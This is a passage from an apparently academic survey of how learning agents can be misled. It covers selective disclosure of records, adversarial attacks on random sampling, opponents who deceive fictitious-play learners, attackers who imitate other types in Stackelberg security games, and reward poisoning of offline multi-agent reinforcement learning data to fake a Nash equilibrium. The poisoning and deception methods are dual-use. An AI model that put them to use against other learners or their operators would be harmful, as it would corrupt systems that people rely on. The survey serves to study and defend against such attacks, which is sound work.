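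If the agent knew that the counterpart had made 100 deals, it would notice that 44 were missing and conclude that they were betrayals. Gao shows that when the receiver knows how much data the sender has, every attempt to mislead it fails in this way. The more uncertain the receiver is about the amount of data, the more room senders have for imitation.

An agent can treat missing evidence as bad news only if it knows what the sender wants it to believe, roughly how many records the sender holds, and what a complete record would look like for each type of counterpart. A reliable count of all deals would supply the number of records, but a website operator who hides betrayals has no reason to publish that count.

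### Having to disclose one record out of two

Knowing exactly how many records are missing is not always enough. Bird and Frug (2026), in *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence*, study a sender that observes two genuine signals each period and must disclose exactly one. The classic argument does not apply because an honest sender is not allowed to prove itself by showing both signals.

Suppose that honest counterparts honour 80% of deals and dishonest ones 50%, that two deals finish in every period, and that the counterpart must publish one of them. An honest counterpart has to publish an honoured deal when it honoured both, so it does so in at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of periods. A dishonest counterpart can publish an honoured deal unless it broke both, which allows a rate of up to 1 - 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. Both types can therefore publish honoured deals at the same rate, such as 70%. If they do,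 the agent learns nothing from the published record about which type it faces, however long the record gets.

In general, if an honest counterpart honours a share g of its deals and a dishonest one a share b, the two can produce identical records when

g² ≤ 1 - (1 - b)²

If g is 90% and b is 50%, the left side is 81% and the right side is 75%, so the condition fails. Bird and Frug prove that, in that case, the agent eventually learns the truth whatever the counterpart does.

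An honest counterpart would take part in this because it gains nothing from proving itself further once the agent's belief is high enough for acceptance. In the model, the agent accepts the counterpart in every period when it thinks the counterpart is likely enough to be honest. At first, both types publish honoured deals whenever they can. Once the belief crosses the threshold for acceptance, both can switch to the common rate, which keeps the agent's belief from changing.

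Bayes' rule limits how much selective sampling can increase trust, because the agent's beliefs must still be right on average. Suppose a third of counterparts are honest. With these honour rates, Trust earns 0.4 per deal from honest counterparts and loses 0.5 to dishonest ones, so it breaks even when the chance of honesty is 5/9. If the agent held exactly this belief whenever it chose Trust, it would trust (1/3)/(5/9) = 60% of counterparts, compared with only the honest third if it learned the truth.

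Bird and Frug show that counterparts can use a more elaborate strategy to bring the long-run acceptance rate arbitrarily close to this ceiling, if the agent's initial belief is not too near the threshold. In this example, the agent would then earn almost nothing from trusting, about the same as if it had refused everybody. With full information, it would earn an average of 0.13 per counterpart and deal.

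The sender does not have to know the truth at the start. In another of their examples, a politician wants to find out which of two reforms is right, and a bureaucrat wants to prevent both. In each period, the bureaucrat sees two signals and must report one. Each signal has a 60% chance of pointing to the right reform. If he picks at random for the first seven periods, he learns enough from the signals he withholds to stop the politician from learning anything more. A politician who requires 95% confidence then never acts. If each signal is right 80% of the time, the bureaucrat cannot prevent her from learning the truth.

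A large sample can also make the agent easier to manipulate. *Frequentist Persuasion* (Sood and Best, 2025) models a receiver that learns what a sender's messages mean by counting how often each message went with each state in a sample of past cases. The sender knows how large the sample will be and chooses how its messages depend on the state. If the sample is very large, the sender can predict the receiver's estimates and make its messages just informative enough to persuade, which leaves the receiver no better off than it would be without them. If the sample is small, the estimates vary by chance, so the sender has to make its messages more informative to remain convincing. For many problems, the receiver is therefore best off with a limited amount of data, although more data would always help if the sender's behaviour were fixed.

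### When selection helps the agent

Selected data can be more informative than random data. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees n random observations with one who sees the n highest from a larger batch. For example, an examiner could choose a question at random or let the student choose the easiest of ten. Each observation equals the quantity the evaluator wants to know plus random noise, and the evaluator knows how the selection works.

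Choosing the highest observation pushes the result up, but an evaluator who expects this can allow for it. The observation's usefulness then depends on whether the highest of a batch is more or less predictable than a random draw. If the noise is normally distributed, very high values are rare, and the standard deviation of the highest of ten draws is only 0.59 times that of a single draw, so the selected observation is more informative than a random one. If the noise is exponentially distributed, extremely high values are more common, and the standard deviation of the highest of ten draws is 1.24 times that of a single draw, so the evaluator would be better off with a random observation.

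The exact condition for a single observation depends on F, the probability that the noise falls below a given value. A larger batch helps the evaluator in every decision of the kind studied if the logarithm of -log F is concave, and hurts if it is convex. For the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extreme values, this function is linear, so selection makes no difference. With normal noise, the highest observation comes to reveal the true value completely as the batch grows without limit.

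These results depend on how the sender selects. Di Tillio and colleagues show that when noise is normally distributed, the evaluator gains from seeing the highest observations but loses if the sender hides everything below a cutoff. An examiner who lets students choose their questions may therefore learn more, while one who sees only answers above a certain mark learns less.

Yes/no records can also remain informative after selection. Suppose that honest counterparts honour 90% of deals and dishonest ones 50%, and that the agent knows a counterpart has shown it the better of two deals. If the agent sees a betrayal, both deals must have been betrayals, which happens 1% of the time with an honest counterpart and 25% of the time with a dishonest one. The betrayal is therefore 25 times as likely to come from a dishonest counterpart as from an honest one, compared with 5 times if the deal had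 been chosen at random. An honoured deal, however, is only 1.3 times as likely to come from an honest counterpart, down from 1.8 times.

The benefits disappear if the agent does not realise that the data were selected. An earlier version of Di Tillio and colleagues' paper, from 2018, treats this as a separate case. An agent that mistakes the easiest of ten exam questions for a typical one will overestimate the student, however precise the observation is.

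### Whether people correct for selection

Experiments suggest that many people don't make this correction. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017) reports tightly controlled experiments in which participants had to account for information they did not see, much as news readers must when the media report events but not their absence. Some participants corrected fully for the selection. Many others ignored the missing information, and their stated beliefs were exactly what complete neglect would produce.

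In the published version, Enke reports that a substantial fraction of participants took the average of the sample they saw as the average of the whole population. In the deal, somebody who follows this rule believes the 71% honour rate on the website. The exact match with complete neglect suggests that these participants made no attempt at a correction, rather than attempting one and getting the arithmetic slightly wrong. This matters for the theory because unravelling requires a receiver that responds to missing records, and these participants did not respond to them at all.

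Selection neglect also affects investment decisions. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of it in a game where participants could learn from other people's outcomes. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. A likely reason is that skilled investors reject more bad projects, so fewer failures appear in the record, and an onlooker who ignores this overestimates how often projects in general succeed. The bias was milder when the investors' information was more closely correlated.

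*Persuasion Bias in Science* describes an experiment based on an early version of the model by Di Tillio and colleagues. One participant, the researcher, could use private information to select a favourable sample, and another, the evaluator, decided whether to approve the result. The researchers behaved as the theory predicts, but the evaluators deviated from it significantly. The researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

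The evidence therefore supports the theory's account of how senders select more than its account of how receivers respond. Not everyone neglects selection, since some of Enke's participants fully corrected for it. But a buyer in a real market usually has less information than a participant in a controlled experiment, and may not know that a filter exists.

### Drawing the sample at random

An agent with access to all the records can draw its own random sample instead of relying on someone else's selection. A common method for long streams is reservoir sampling, in which the agent stores the first k records, then stores each later record with probability k/i, where i is its position in the stream. Each newly stored record replaces a randomly chosen one already in the sample. Every record in the stream is equally likely to end up in the final sample.

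This works for any stream that was complete before sampling began. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) examines an adversary that sees the current sample before choosing the next record. Suppose each record is a number between 0 and 1, such as the size of a deal, and the agent stores each one with some fixed probability. The adversary first sends 0.5. If the agent stores it, all later numbers will be higher, starting with 0.75. Otherwise, all later numbers will be lower, starting with 0.25. The adversary keeps sending the midpoint of the remaining range.

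Every number the agent stores is then smaller than all the numbers that come after it, and every number it does not store is larger than all the numbers that come after it. The final sample therefore consists of exactly the smallest numbers in the stream. Although the agent chose at random each time, the median of its sample is far from the median of the stream. The same attack works almost as well against reservoir sampling.

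In practice, the adversary would soon run out of numbers. Each step halves the range, so 1,000 steps require numbers with 1,000 binary digits. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that a larger sample protects the agent when the number of possible values is limited. Suppose that the agent wants the sample share of every category in a collection R to lie within ε of its share in the stream, with a probability of at least 1 - δ. With reservoir sampling, it is enough to store

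k ≥ 2 × (ln|R| + ln(2/δ))/ε²

records, where |R| is the number of categories. Against a stream fixed in advance, the formula has the same form, but a measure of complexity called the VC dimension takes the place of ln|R|. This measure is only 1 for categories such as "deals below a certain size", no matter how many sizes are possible.

For example, an agent may want to know what share of deals falls below each of a million possible sizes, to within 5 percentage points and with 99% probability. Under the formula, it needs about 15,300 records, or about 26,300 if there are a trillion possible sizes. The sample has to grow somewhat with the number of possible sizes, because the halving attack defeats any reservoir smaller than a constant times ln|R|/ln n in a stream of n records.

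An agent that only wants to know the honour rate is much less vulnerable, because it tracks a single category. About 4,200 records are enough for the same precision, which is within a constant factor of what it would need if the stream were fixed in advance. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) also presents the proof for reservoir sampling. The proof compares the number of honoured deals in the stream so far with an estimate of that number, which is the share of honoured deals in the sample multiplied by the length of the stream. When the next record is an honoured deal, the count rises by one and the estimate rises by one on average. When it is a betrayal, the count stays the same and so, on average, does the estimate. The adversary chooses the record but cannot influence the random draw that decides whether the agent stores it, so it can only make the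 estimate differ from the count by luck.

A random sample represents only the stream the agent draws it from. If the website removes 60% of the betrayals before the records reach the agent, a random sample of any size will still show an honour rate of about 71%.

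## What theory says about opponents who mislead by their own play

An opponent that misleads a learner through its own actions needs no access to the records. Suppose that an agent starts out trusting a counterpart, remembers every deal, and keeps trusting as long as the counterpart has honoured at least two-thirds of them. The counterpart honours the first 67 of 100 deals and betrays the agent in the other 33. Its honour rate never drops below two-thirds, so the agent trusts it every time. If the agent gains 1 from each honoured deal and loses 2 on each betrayal, it gains 67 and then loses 66.

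The counterpart gained little by staging its behaviour in this way. It could have announced that it would honour each deal with a probability of two-thirds. Trust would then have been no worse for the agent than Refuse, and an agent that trusts in such cases would also have suffered about 33 betrayals. No other order of honoured and betrayed deals would have produced more than 34 betrayals, because the agent stops trusting once the share of honoured deals falls below two-thirds. The counterpart gains much more from staging if the deals differ in size and the agent counts them without weighting them by size. If the last 33 deals are ten times as large as the others, the agent gains 67 from the honoured deals and loses 660 from the betrayed ones.

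### Deceiving a learner that counts

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* measures what an opponent can gain by misleading a learner over time. The paper's main learner uses fictitious play, meaning that it plays the best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. Computer scientists call this method empirical risk minimisation or "follow the leader".

The paper compares deception with the best strategy that the opponent could announce in advance and stick to. This is the leader's strategy in a Stackelberg game, where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds after seeing it. The announced strategy may be random, since a player who publishes its probabilities is unpredictable but does not deceive anybody. Over T rounds, the deception bonus is

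(highest total payoff from any sequence of T actions) - T × (expected payoff per round from the best announced strategy)

In one of the paper's games, the bonus grows with the number of rounds. The opponent chooses Left or Right, and the learner chooses Left, Right or Pass. The learner wins 1 from the opponent if their choices match and loses 1 to the opponent if their choices are opposite. Pass earns the learner a tiny amount and the opponent nothing. If the opponent has to announce its strategy, it can do no better than pick Left and Right with equal probability. The learner then passes, and the opponent earns 0.

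Suppose the opponent makes no announcement and alternates between Right and Left. The learner chooses Left in the first round because it has no evidence and breaks ties in favor of Left.

| Round | Opponent's past actions | Learner plays | Opponent plays | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Left | Right | 1 |
| 2 | 1 Right | Right | Left | 1 |
| 3 | 1 Left, 1 Right | Pass | Right | 0 |
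| 4 | 1 Left, 2 Right | Right | Left | 1 |
| 5 | 2 Left, 2 Right | Pass | Right | 0 |
| 6 | 2 Left, 3 Right | Right | Left | 1 |

From the third round on, the opponent wins every second round. After an even number of rounds T, its total is T/2 + 1, or 51 after 100 rounds, and all of it is deception bonus. The learner's counts are correct throughout, but it makes the mistake of ignoring the order of the actions, which would have let it predict every one.

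A variation adds an action, Strike, that gives the opponent a large prize B at the learner's expense if the learner passes in the same round, and nothing otherwise. The opponent plays Right and then Left, which makes the learner pass in the third round, when the opponent plays Strike. An opponent that announces its strategy can play Strike only with a tiny probability, because the learner would otherwise stop passing, so its expected total payoff stays close to zero. The bonus is therefore at least about B, and B can be any size.

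Other games have no deception bonus. In the paper's example, one of the learner's two actions always pays it 1 and the other always pays it 0. The opponent would earn 10 in a round if the learner took the second action, but no history of play makes that action look better. The opponent therefore earns 1 per round, the same as it would by announcing its strategy. An agent loses nothing from a wrong opponent model if its best action is the same whatever the opponent does.

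### How hard it is to find the best deception

The best deception can be much more complicated than alternating between two actions. In another of the paper's games, the opponent has five actions and wins a prize only if the learner's scores for all its ordinary actions are exactly equal. The payoffs contain the prime numbers 11, 13, 17 and 19, so making the scores equal takes 12,900 rounds, and the opponent cannot win the prize before round 12,901.

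*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* proves that finding a nearly optimal sequence against this learner is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The result holds even in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. It also holds if the opponent accepts any fixed fraction of the best total, or a shortfall of up to T^α for a constant α between 0 and 1.

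The proof turns a logic puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula is satisfied. Each of the opponent's ordinary actions sets one variable, and the learner exposes itself to a huge loss only if the opponent's past actions form a solution. A method that reliably found good deceptions would therefore solve the puzzle, and computer scientists know no efficient way to do that.

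This result gives a learner little practical protection. The puzzle requires a game with many actions, but in small games the opponent can calculate its best sequence exactly. The learner's next choice depends only on the counts, so the opponent only has to work out the best total for each combination of counts. With two actions and 1,000 rounds, there are about 500,000 combinations, which an ordinary computer can handle. The opponent may not even need the best sequence. In the game of Left, Right and Pass, it can find a profitable one without a computer.

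A learner that forgets old evidence can also be deceived. If it remembers only the last m actions, an opponent whose payoffs are never negative can get at least half of the highest possible total payoff. The opponent divides the game into blocks of m rounds, uses one block to fill the learner's memory with the actions that will help most later, and exploits the learner's response in the next. For a fixed number of actions, the planning time grows only polynomially with m. A learner that gives more weight to recent actions likewise lets a dishonest opponent replace its record sooner.

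Keeping the learning rule secret also offers limited protection. An opponent that knows only that the learner uses one of several rules with the same memory length can prepare a sequence of actions for each rule, try them out and gradually favour those that earn the most reward. In a long game, this still gets it close to half of the best total reward. The proof assumes that the opponent has a neutral action it can use to clear the learner's memory.

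The researchers estimated the typical size of the bonus by generating games with random payoffs between -1 and 1 and running 500 trials for each setting. The average bonus was much larger in zero-sum games than in games with independent payoffs for the two players, where it was consistently low. It rose with the number of actions in zero-sum games but stayed fairly flat in the others. In both kinds of game it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. The researchers suggest that deception gains less where the players can find an outcome that suits them both. However, a low average is weak evidence about any particular game, and the payoffs of real business deals are not random.

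### Imitating another type of opponent

A learner may also be the one that commits first. Security agencies, for example, plan random patrols that an attacker can watch before choosing a target, and scheduling systems at Los Angeles airport and the US Coast Guard build on models of this situation. A defender who does not know what the attacker wants can try several patrol schedules, observe how he responds to each, and work out the best schedule against the preferences his responses suggest. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows what happens if he responds as a different type of attacker would.

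In their example, the defender has one guard for two targets, A and B. She loses 1 if the attacker hits an unguarded target and nothing if the guard is there. The attacker gains 3 from hitting A unguarded, 1 from hitting B unguarded, and nothing from hitting a guarded target. The defender's best schedule guards A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, so the attacker expects 3/4 from either target (1/4 × 3 from A, 3/4 × 1 from B). By the usual convention, he breaks the tie in the defender's favour and attacks A, so she expects -1/4.

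Now suppose the attacker responds to every schedule as if A were worth only 1 to him. The defender concludes that he values the targets equally and guards each with probability 1/2. He attacks A, which is consistent with the values he is feigning. His expected payoff doubles to 1/2 × 3 = 3/2, and hers falls to -1/2. She cannot detect the deception from his behaviour, since an attacker who really valued the targets equally would behave the same way.

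The defender could have guarded each target half the time without learning anything, because she can calculate this strategy from her own payoffs alone. It is her maximin strategy, the one with the best worst-case payoff. Gan and colleagues' main result is that the attacker always has a best lie that leads her to a maximin strategy. A lie cannot push her below her maximin payoff, because she would then prefer to play the maximin strategy. At any given target, less protection is better for him and worse for her, so he wants the target he attacks to have the least protection that still gives her the maximin payoff, which is what the maximin strategy provides.

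The attacker can pretend that the game is zero-sum, so that every loss to the defender is an equal gain to him. Maximin is the best commitment in a zero-sum game, so a defender who believes him will choose it. This is one of his best lies whenever her maximin strategy gives every target some protection but none complete protection. The defender gains nothing from having tried to learn, and loses only the resources she spent trying.

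Gan and colleagues assume that the attacker never stops deceiving the defender. He might gain even more by stopping once she has settled on a schedule, but this would alert her to the deception. They also leave out both sides' losses while the defender is learning, because they assume that she learns quickly and then uses the same schedule for a long time.

Imitation works in the same way outside security. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) prove that a follower can lead the leader to any outcome that gives her at least her maximin payoff, and to no others. To find the best of these outcomes for himself, the follower works out the best leader strategy for each of his own actions, given that she must get at least that payoff. Each of these calculations is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.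 He can then construct false payoffs that produce the outcome, also in polynomial time. Finding consistent false payoffs is therefore computationally easy, whereas finding the best sequence of actions against a learner that counts its opponent's past actions can be intractable.

One of their examples amounts to a negotiation over one unit of money. The leader offers a split, and the follower accepts or walks away to an outside option worth 0.1. If the leader knows this, she offers him 0.1 and keeps 0.9. If he consistently behaves as if his outside option were worth 0.99, she learns to offer 0.99 and keeps 0.01. Her maximin payoff is zero because he could always walk away, so this floor gives her almost no protection.

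### Committing to a policy in advance

The attacker's lie succeeds because the defender always plays the schedule that is best against the type she believes she has found. She can instead commit in advance to a policy that fixes which schedule she will play for each type she might learn. The attacker knows this policy and chooses which type to imitate accordingly.

In the example with two targets, a small change of coverage is enough to remove the attacker's reason to lie. Suppose he either values A at 3, as before, or values both targets at 1. If the defender learns that he values them equally, she still guards A with probability 1/2 but guards B with probability 0.49. An attacker who did value them equally would now strictly prefer B, so one who values A at 3 has to attack B if he wants to pretend to value them equally. That gets him 0.51 × 1 = 0.51, which is less than the 3/4 he gets by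 acting on his true preferences.

She shouldn't make the same change whatever she learns. If she learned the truth about an attacker who values A at 3 and then guarded A with probability 0.75 and B with only 0.24, he would attack B and she would expect -0.76 instead of -0.25. Her policy should therefore leave the schedule for that case unchanged. The policy then lowers her expected payoff only when the attacker really does value both targets equally, from -0.50 to -0.51.

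Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, calculate the value of such a policy for a ranger who protects two conservation areas from a poacher. The poacher is equally likely to be either of two types. The first type values a successful hunt much more in the first area than in the second, while the second type values the two areas equally. If both types act on their true preferences, the ranger's average payoff is 0.25. If she ignores the possibility of imitation, the first type imitates the second and her average falls to 0. She also averages 0 if she uses a single schedule designed for the mix of types. Under the best policy, she adjusts her patrols so that anyone who behaves like the second type has to hunt in the second area, where the first type expects to lose money. Her average is then 0.2475, close to the 0.25 she would get without deception.

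Gan and colleagues show that in general Stackelberg games, even finding a policy close to the best one is NP-hard. The leader can, however, efficiently calculate the best policy among those that randomise between strategies for each type and make honesty every type's best choice. Security games are easier, because a defender with a finite list of attacker types can find a policy with the best worst-case guarantee in polynomial time. The guarantee compares her payoff against each type with what she would have received if he had been honest.

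Gan, Guo and colleagues tested such policies on randomly generated security games with 100 possible attacker types. When all the types were randomly generated, the defender lost very little by ignoring manipulation. She lost much more when the games always included a type whose interests were directly opposed to hers, because every other type could gain by imitating it. The best policy sometimes earned her almost as much as she would have earned against an honest attacker. The value of a policy therefore depends heavily on which false identities the defender would believe. If the attacker's interests really are directly opposed to hers, no policy can improve on her maximin payoff.

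The same researchers propose a simpler rule for cases without a finite list of types. If the type the defender has learned would be indifferent between several targets, she picks one of them at random, favouring those where an attack would hurt her less, and adjusts her schedule very slightly to make it more attractive. A truthful attacker loses nothing, since he is indifferent between the targets, but an impostor can no longer count on being able to attack the one he really wants. In the tests that included an attacker with opposed interests, this rule usually did better than ignoring manipulation and worse than the best policy.

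Deception can also benefit the leader. Gan, Xu and their co-authors describe a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets -1 if both cooperate and -2 if both defect. The follower always does better by defecting, so a leader who must commit to a single action defects as well. If the follower acts as if he valued mutual cooperation at +1, the leader can safely commit to cooperating. He then has to cooperate too to keep up the act, so both get -1 instead of -2. A learner that treated every false signal as an attack would lose this gain.

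### Learning rules that limit regret

A learner that doesn't know which types it might face can instead choose a rule with a guarantee against every opponent. Such guarantees usually concern regret, which is how much more the learner would have earned by playing the best single action throughout. A rule has "no regret" if its average regret per round approaches zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does. The learner that counts does not meet this standard. In the game of Left, Right and Pass, it loses 51 over 100 rounds, while always passing would have lost nothing.

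In a zero-sum game, an opponent cannot raise its long-run average payoff by misleading a learner that uses a no-regret rule. Whatever mixture of actions the opponent has played, some fixed action would have earned the learner at least its maximin payoff against that mixture. Over many rounds, the learner averages nearly as much as that action would have earned, or more, so the opponent cannot average more than it could by announcing its strategy in advance.

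A small change to fictitious play is enough to achieve no regret. Li and Tewari (2017), in *Sampled Fictitious Play is Hannan Consistent*, study a learner that tosses a coin for each past round, keeps the rounds that come up heads, and plays the best response to those. This random sampling makes the learner's next action hard to predict if it tosses all the coins again before every choice.

If the learner tosses one coin for each round to decide whether that round enters its sample, and keeps the result for the rest of the game, an opponent that adapts to it can make its regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Suppose the learner has two actions. In odd rounds, the opponent gives both a reward of 0. The learner's choice reveals which action is ahead in its sample, and that action stays ahead in the next round because the zero rewards don't change either total. The opponent then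 gives that action a reward of 0 and the other a reward of almost 1.

In this way the learner earns at most 2 in expectation over the whole game, all of it in early rounds when its sample is empty. The two actions together would have earned at least 0.45T, so the better one would have earned at least 0.225T. The learner's expected regret is therefore at least 0.225T - 2, or 223 over 1,000 rounds.

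If the learner tosses fresh coins in every round, the opponent learns nothing from the learner's last choice about the next one that it could not already calculate from the history. Li and Tewari prove that regret then grows only slightly faster than the square root of T, even against an opponent that adapts. Reusing the coins is harmless if the opponent fixes all its actions in advance. The halving attack on random sampling in the previous section also works only if the adversary can react to what is in the sample.

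The proven limit guarantees low average regret only in very long games. With two actions and payoffs between -1 and 1, it allows an average regret of almost 1 per round after a million rounds, and about 0.1 after 100 million. Actual regret may be far lower, and other rules have better guarantees, especially if there are many actions.

In games that are not zero-sum, having no regret may not be enough to protect a learner from a misleading opponent. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* recounts a 2019 result by Deng, Schneider and Sivan that an opponent can earn more than its Stackelberg payoff against a common class of no-regret learners. These learners rarely play an action that would have done clearly worse than another in the rounds so far. The following game illustrates the problem.

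| Learner's action | Learner earns if opponent honours / betrays | Opponent earns if it honours / betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.1 / -1 | 0 / 0 |
| Wait | 0 / 0 | -2 / 2 |
| Sue | -1 / 1 | -2 / -2 |

The opponent honours 50 deals and then betrays 50. A learner that counts past moves trusts at first, but about five betrayals wipe out its gains, and it switches to Wait. It keeps waiting until the end because the 50 honoured deals still make Sue look like a losing choice. The opponent earns 2 in each of about 45 rounds, or roughly 90 in total. With an announced strategy, it could earn no more than zero. The learner would sue unless the opponent honoured at least half of the deals, and at that rate the opponent's gains from Wait would at best offset its losses.

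The learner has almost no regret by the usual definition, because it earns about 0 overall and no single action would have earned more over the 100 rounds. But if it had sued in the rounds when it waited, it would have earned about 45. Li and Tewari define internal regret as the most a learner could have gained by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. Swap regret adds up the gains from the best replacement for each action.

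In the long run, an opponent can average no more than its Stackelberg payoff against a learner with no swap regret. For such a learner, Wait must have been close to a best response to the mixture of actions that the opponent played in the rounds when the learner waited. The opponent could therefore have announced that mixture in advance and got almost the same result, so its average payoff in those rounds cannot be much above its Stackelberg payoff. The same reasoning applies to the learner's other actions.

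The two kinds of regret differ only if the learner has at least three actions. With two actions, replacing one with the other every time means playing the other throughout, so a learner with no ordinary regret has no swap regret either. In larger games, general methods can convert a rule with low ordinary regret into one with low internal regret. According to Li and Tewari, these methods need the learner's probability of choosing each action, which sampled fictitious play does not calculate. The learner could estimate these probabilities by drawing many samples in each round, but Li and Tewari consider this cumbersome.

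### Giving one's own agent false goals

Manipulation can still be profitable under a cap at the Stackelberg payoff, including for people whose own software is learning. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, analyse users who each enter their goals into a learning agent, which then plays against the other users' agents. Advertisers who bid for space through automated tools are a typical case. Each agent minimises regret for the goals it is given, but its user may report false goals.

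In one example, two firms make the same product at a cost of 1/2 per unit, and the market price is 1 minus the total quantity. If both firms tell their agents the true cost, each agent learns to produce 1/6. The price settles at 2/3, and each firm earns 1/36, or about 0.028.

Now suppose that the first firm tells its agent that a unit costs only 3/8. The agent produces 1/4, and the rival's agent learns to cut production to 1/8, its best response. The first firm's true profit rises to 1/32 (about 0.031), while the rival's falls to 1/64 (about 0.016). The rival's agent responds correctly to an accurate record of its opponent's behaviour, but that opponent was given false goals.

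The first firm would also produce 1/4 if it could openly commit to a quantity before its rival chose, so 1/32 is its Stackelberg payoff. A learning rule that caps the opponent's payoff at this level therefore doesn't prevent the manipulation, even though the manipulation costs the rival 44% of its profit.

Even players with a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do, can gain by misreporting their goals to their own learning agents. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that such a player has a reason to do so whenever its Stackelberg outcome differs from the outcome under honest reports and it can choose from a wide enough range of false goals. In a companion paper, they find a similar result for second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. A person bidding directly in such an auction does best to bid their true value, but a person who bids through a learning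 agent can gain by misreporting that value to it. They also find that in first-price auctions, where people bidding directly normally bid below their true value, users prefer to tell their agents the truth.

If both firms in the production example can misreport, they end up telling their agents that a unit costs 2/5. Each agent then produces 1/5, the price falls to 3/5, and each firm earns 1/50, which is 28% less than if both had been honest.

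## Simulations of corrupted data in multi-agent learning

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error which actions earn them the most reward when the others are acting too. They can also learn from an offline dataset, a fixed file of past play that records each situation and each player's action and reward.

Instead of counting past moves, a learning agent can predict its opponent by estimating from the recorded rewards what each player wants, then working out how a rational opponent would act. If someone falsifies the rewards, the agent's model of its opponent will be wrong even if every move is recorded correctly.

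Much of the research on such attacks dates from 2017 to 2024 and consists of theorems about idealised learners and measurements in small simulated games.

### What an attacker changes, and how researchers count the cost

An attacker may change the rewards that the learners see, replace their actions before they take effect, or control another player that they train with. A record with a changed reward is a planted sample because it shows a result that never occurred. A player who behaves unusually during training is staging its behaviour, but the records of that behaviour are genuine.

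The attacker usually has a target policy, a particular way of playing that it wants the learners to adopt. With an offline dataset, the attack succeeds if they adopt it, and the size of the attack is the sum of all the changes to the rewards. Changing one reward from -1 to 1 gives a size of 2, and so does changing 20 rewards by 0.1 each.

Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study attacks on programs that learn while they play. They measure the attacker's loss by how often the learners depart from the target policy, and its interference by the number of actions it replaces plus the total size of its changes to rewards. They call an attack successful if the loss grows more slowly than the number of steps, and efficient if the interference does too. An efficient attacker therefore interferes less per step, on average, as the game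 goes on.

These figures measure the attacker's effort, not the victims' losses. An attack that takes little effort may do great harm or none, depending on the target policy's payoff in the real game.

### Making one outcome look like the only equilibrium

At a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who alters a dataset so that two learners in a zero-sum game will settle on a pair of strategies the attacker has chosen. The pair has to look like the only equilibrium, because learners who find several might pick another one.

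Their central theorem is that a pair of strategies without randomisation is the unique equilibrium exactly when each player would do strictly worse by being the only one to switch. This condition is sufficient because equilibria of a zero-sum game are interchangeable. If there were a second equilibrium, a player could switch to its strategy from that one while the opponent kept its strategy from the first, and earn just as much, which the condition rules out. In a game with several rounds, the condition must hold in every possible situation in every round.

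In rock-paper-scissors, an attacker may have to change only a little. The researchers used a dataset with five of the nine possible combinations of moves, each recorded once, and made "both play rock" the only equilibrium. The rewards below are the first player's, and the second player gets the opposite.

| First player | Second player | Genuine reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | 0 | 0 |
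| Rock | Paper | -1 | 0.01 |
| Rock | Scissors | 1 | 1 |
| Paper | Rock | 1 | -0.01 |
| Scissors | Rock | -1 | -1 |

The attack changes the rewards by a total of 2.02, compared with 4 for a cruder attack that pushes them to their limits. In the altered file, rock narrowly beats paper, so neither player sees a reason to play anything but rock. If both learn from this file, they tie every round and do no worse on average than if they had learned from the original data. But an opponent who knows the real rules can play paper against either of them and win every time.

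More cautious learners allow for error in their estimates. They consider every game whose rewards lie within some margin ρ of the recorded averages, and the attack works for certain only if the target is the unique equilibrium of all those games. Wu and colleagues prove that an attacker can achieve this if

ρ ≤ (b - ι)/(4H)

where b is the largest possible reward, ι is the least that a player must lose by switching, and H is the number of rounds. The file must also contain at least one record of every combination in which one or both players follow the target, for each situation and round. With rewards between -1 and 1 and ι = 0.01, the learners' margin of error can be as large as 0.25 in a game of one round, but only 0.025 in a game of ten. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an attack may also work with less precise data.

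An attacker can make cautious learners predictable, but it generally cannot fake an equilibrium in which the players randomise. Even a slight change in the rewards shifts the exact probabilities, so no single mixture can be the equilibrium of every game that such a learner considers.

The researchers also measured costs in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. They drew the first player's rewards at random, averaging 0.5 for a match and -0.5 for a mismatch, and made "both play heads" the only equilibrium. The average cost was 1.06 with one record per combination, 9.09 with ten and 99.47 with 100. The cost grows in proportion to the amount of genuine data, much like the number of forgeries needed to mislead a learner that counts. An attack that made heads the better choice whatever the other player did cost about twice as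 much, 198.38 with 100 records per combination.

### Why the learners have to be considered together

*Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group, shows that analyzing one learner at a time can overstate how much an attacker must change the rewards. It gives the following game as an example, where the first number in each cell is learner 1's reward and the second is learner 2's.

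| | Learner 2 plays A | Learner 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 plays A | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Learner 1 plays B | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The attacker wants both learners to play A. Each already earns 1 more from A than from B, whatever the other does, so the attacker doesn't need to change anything.

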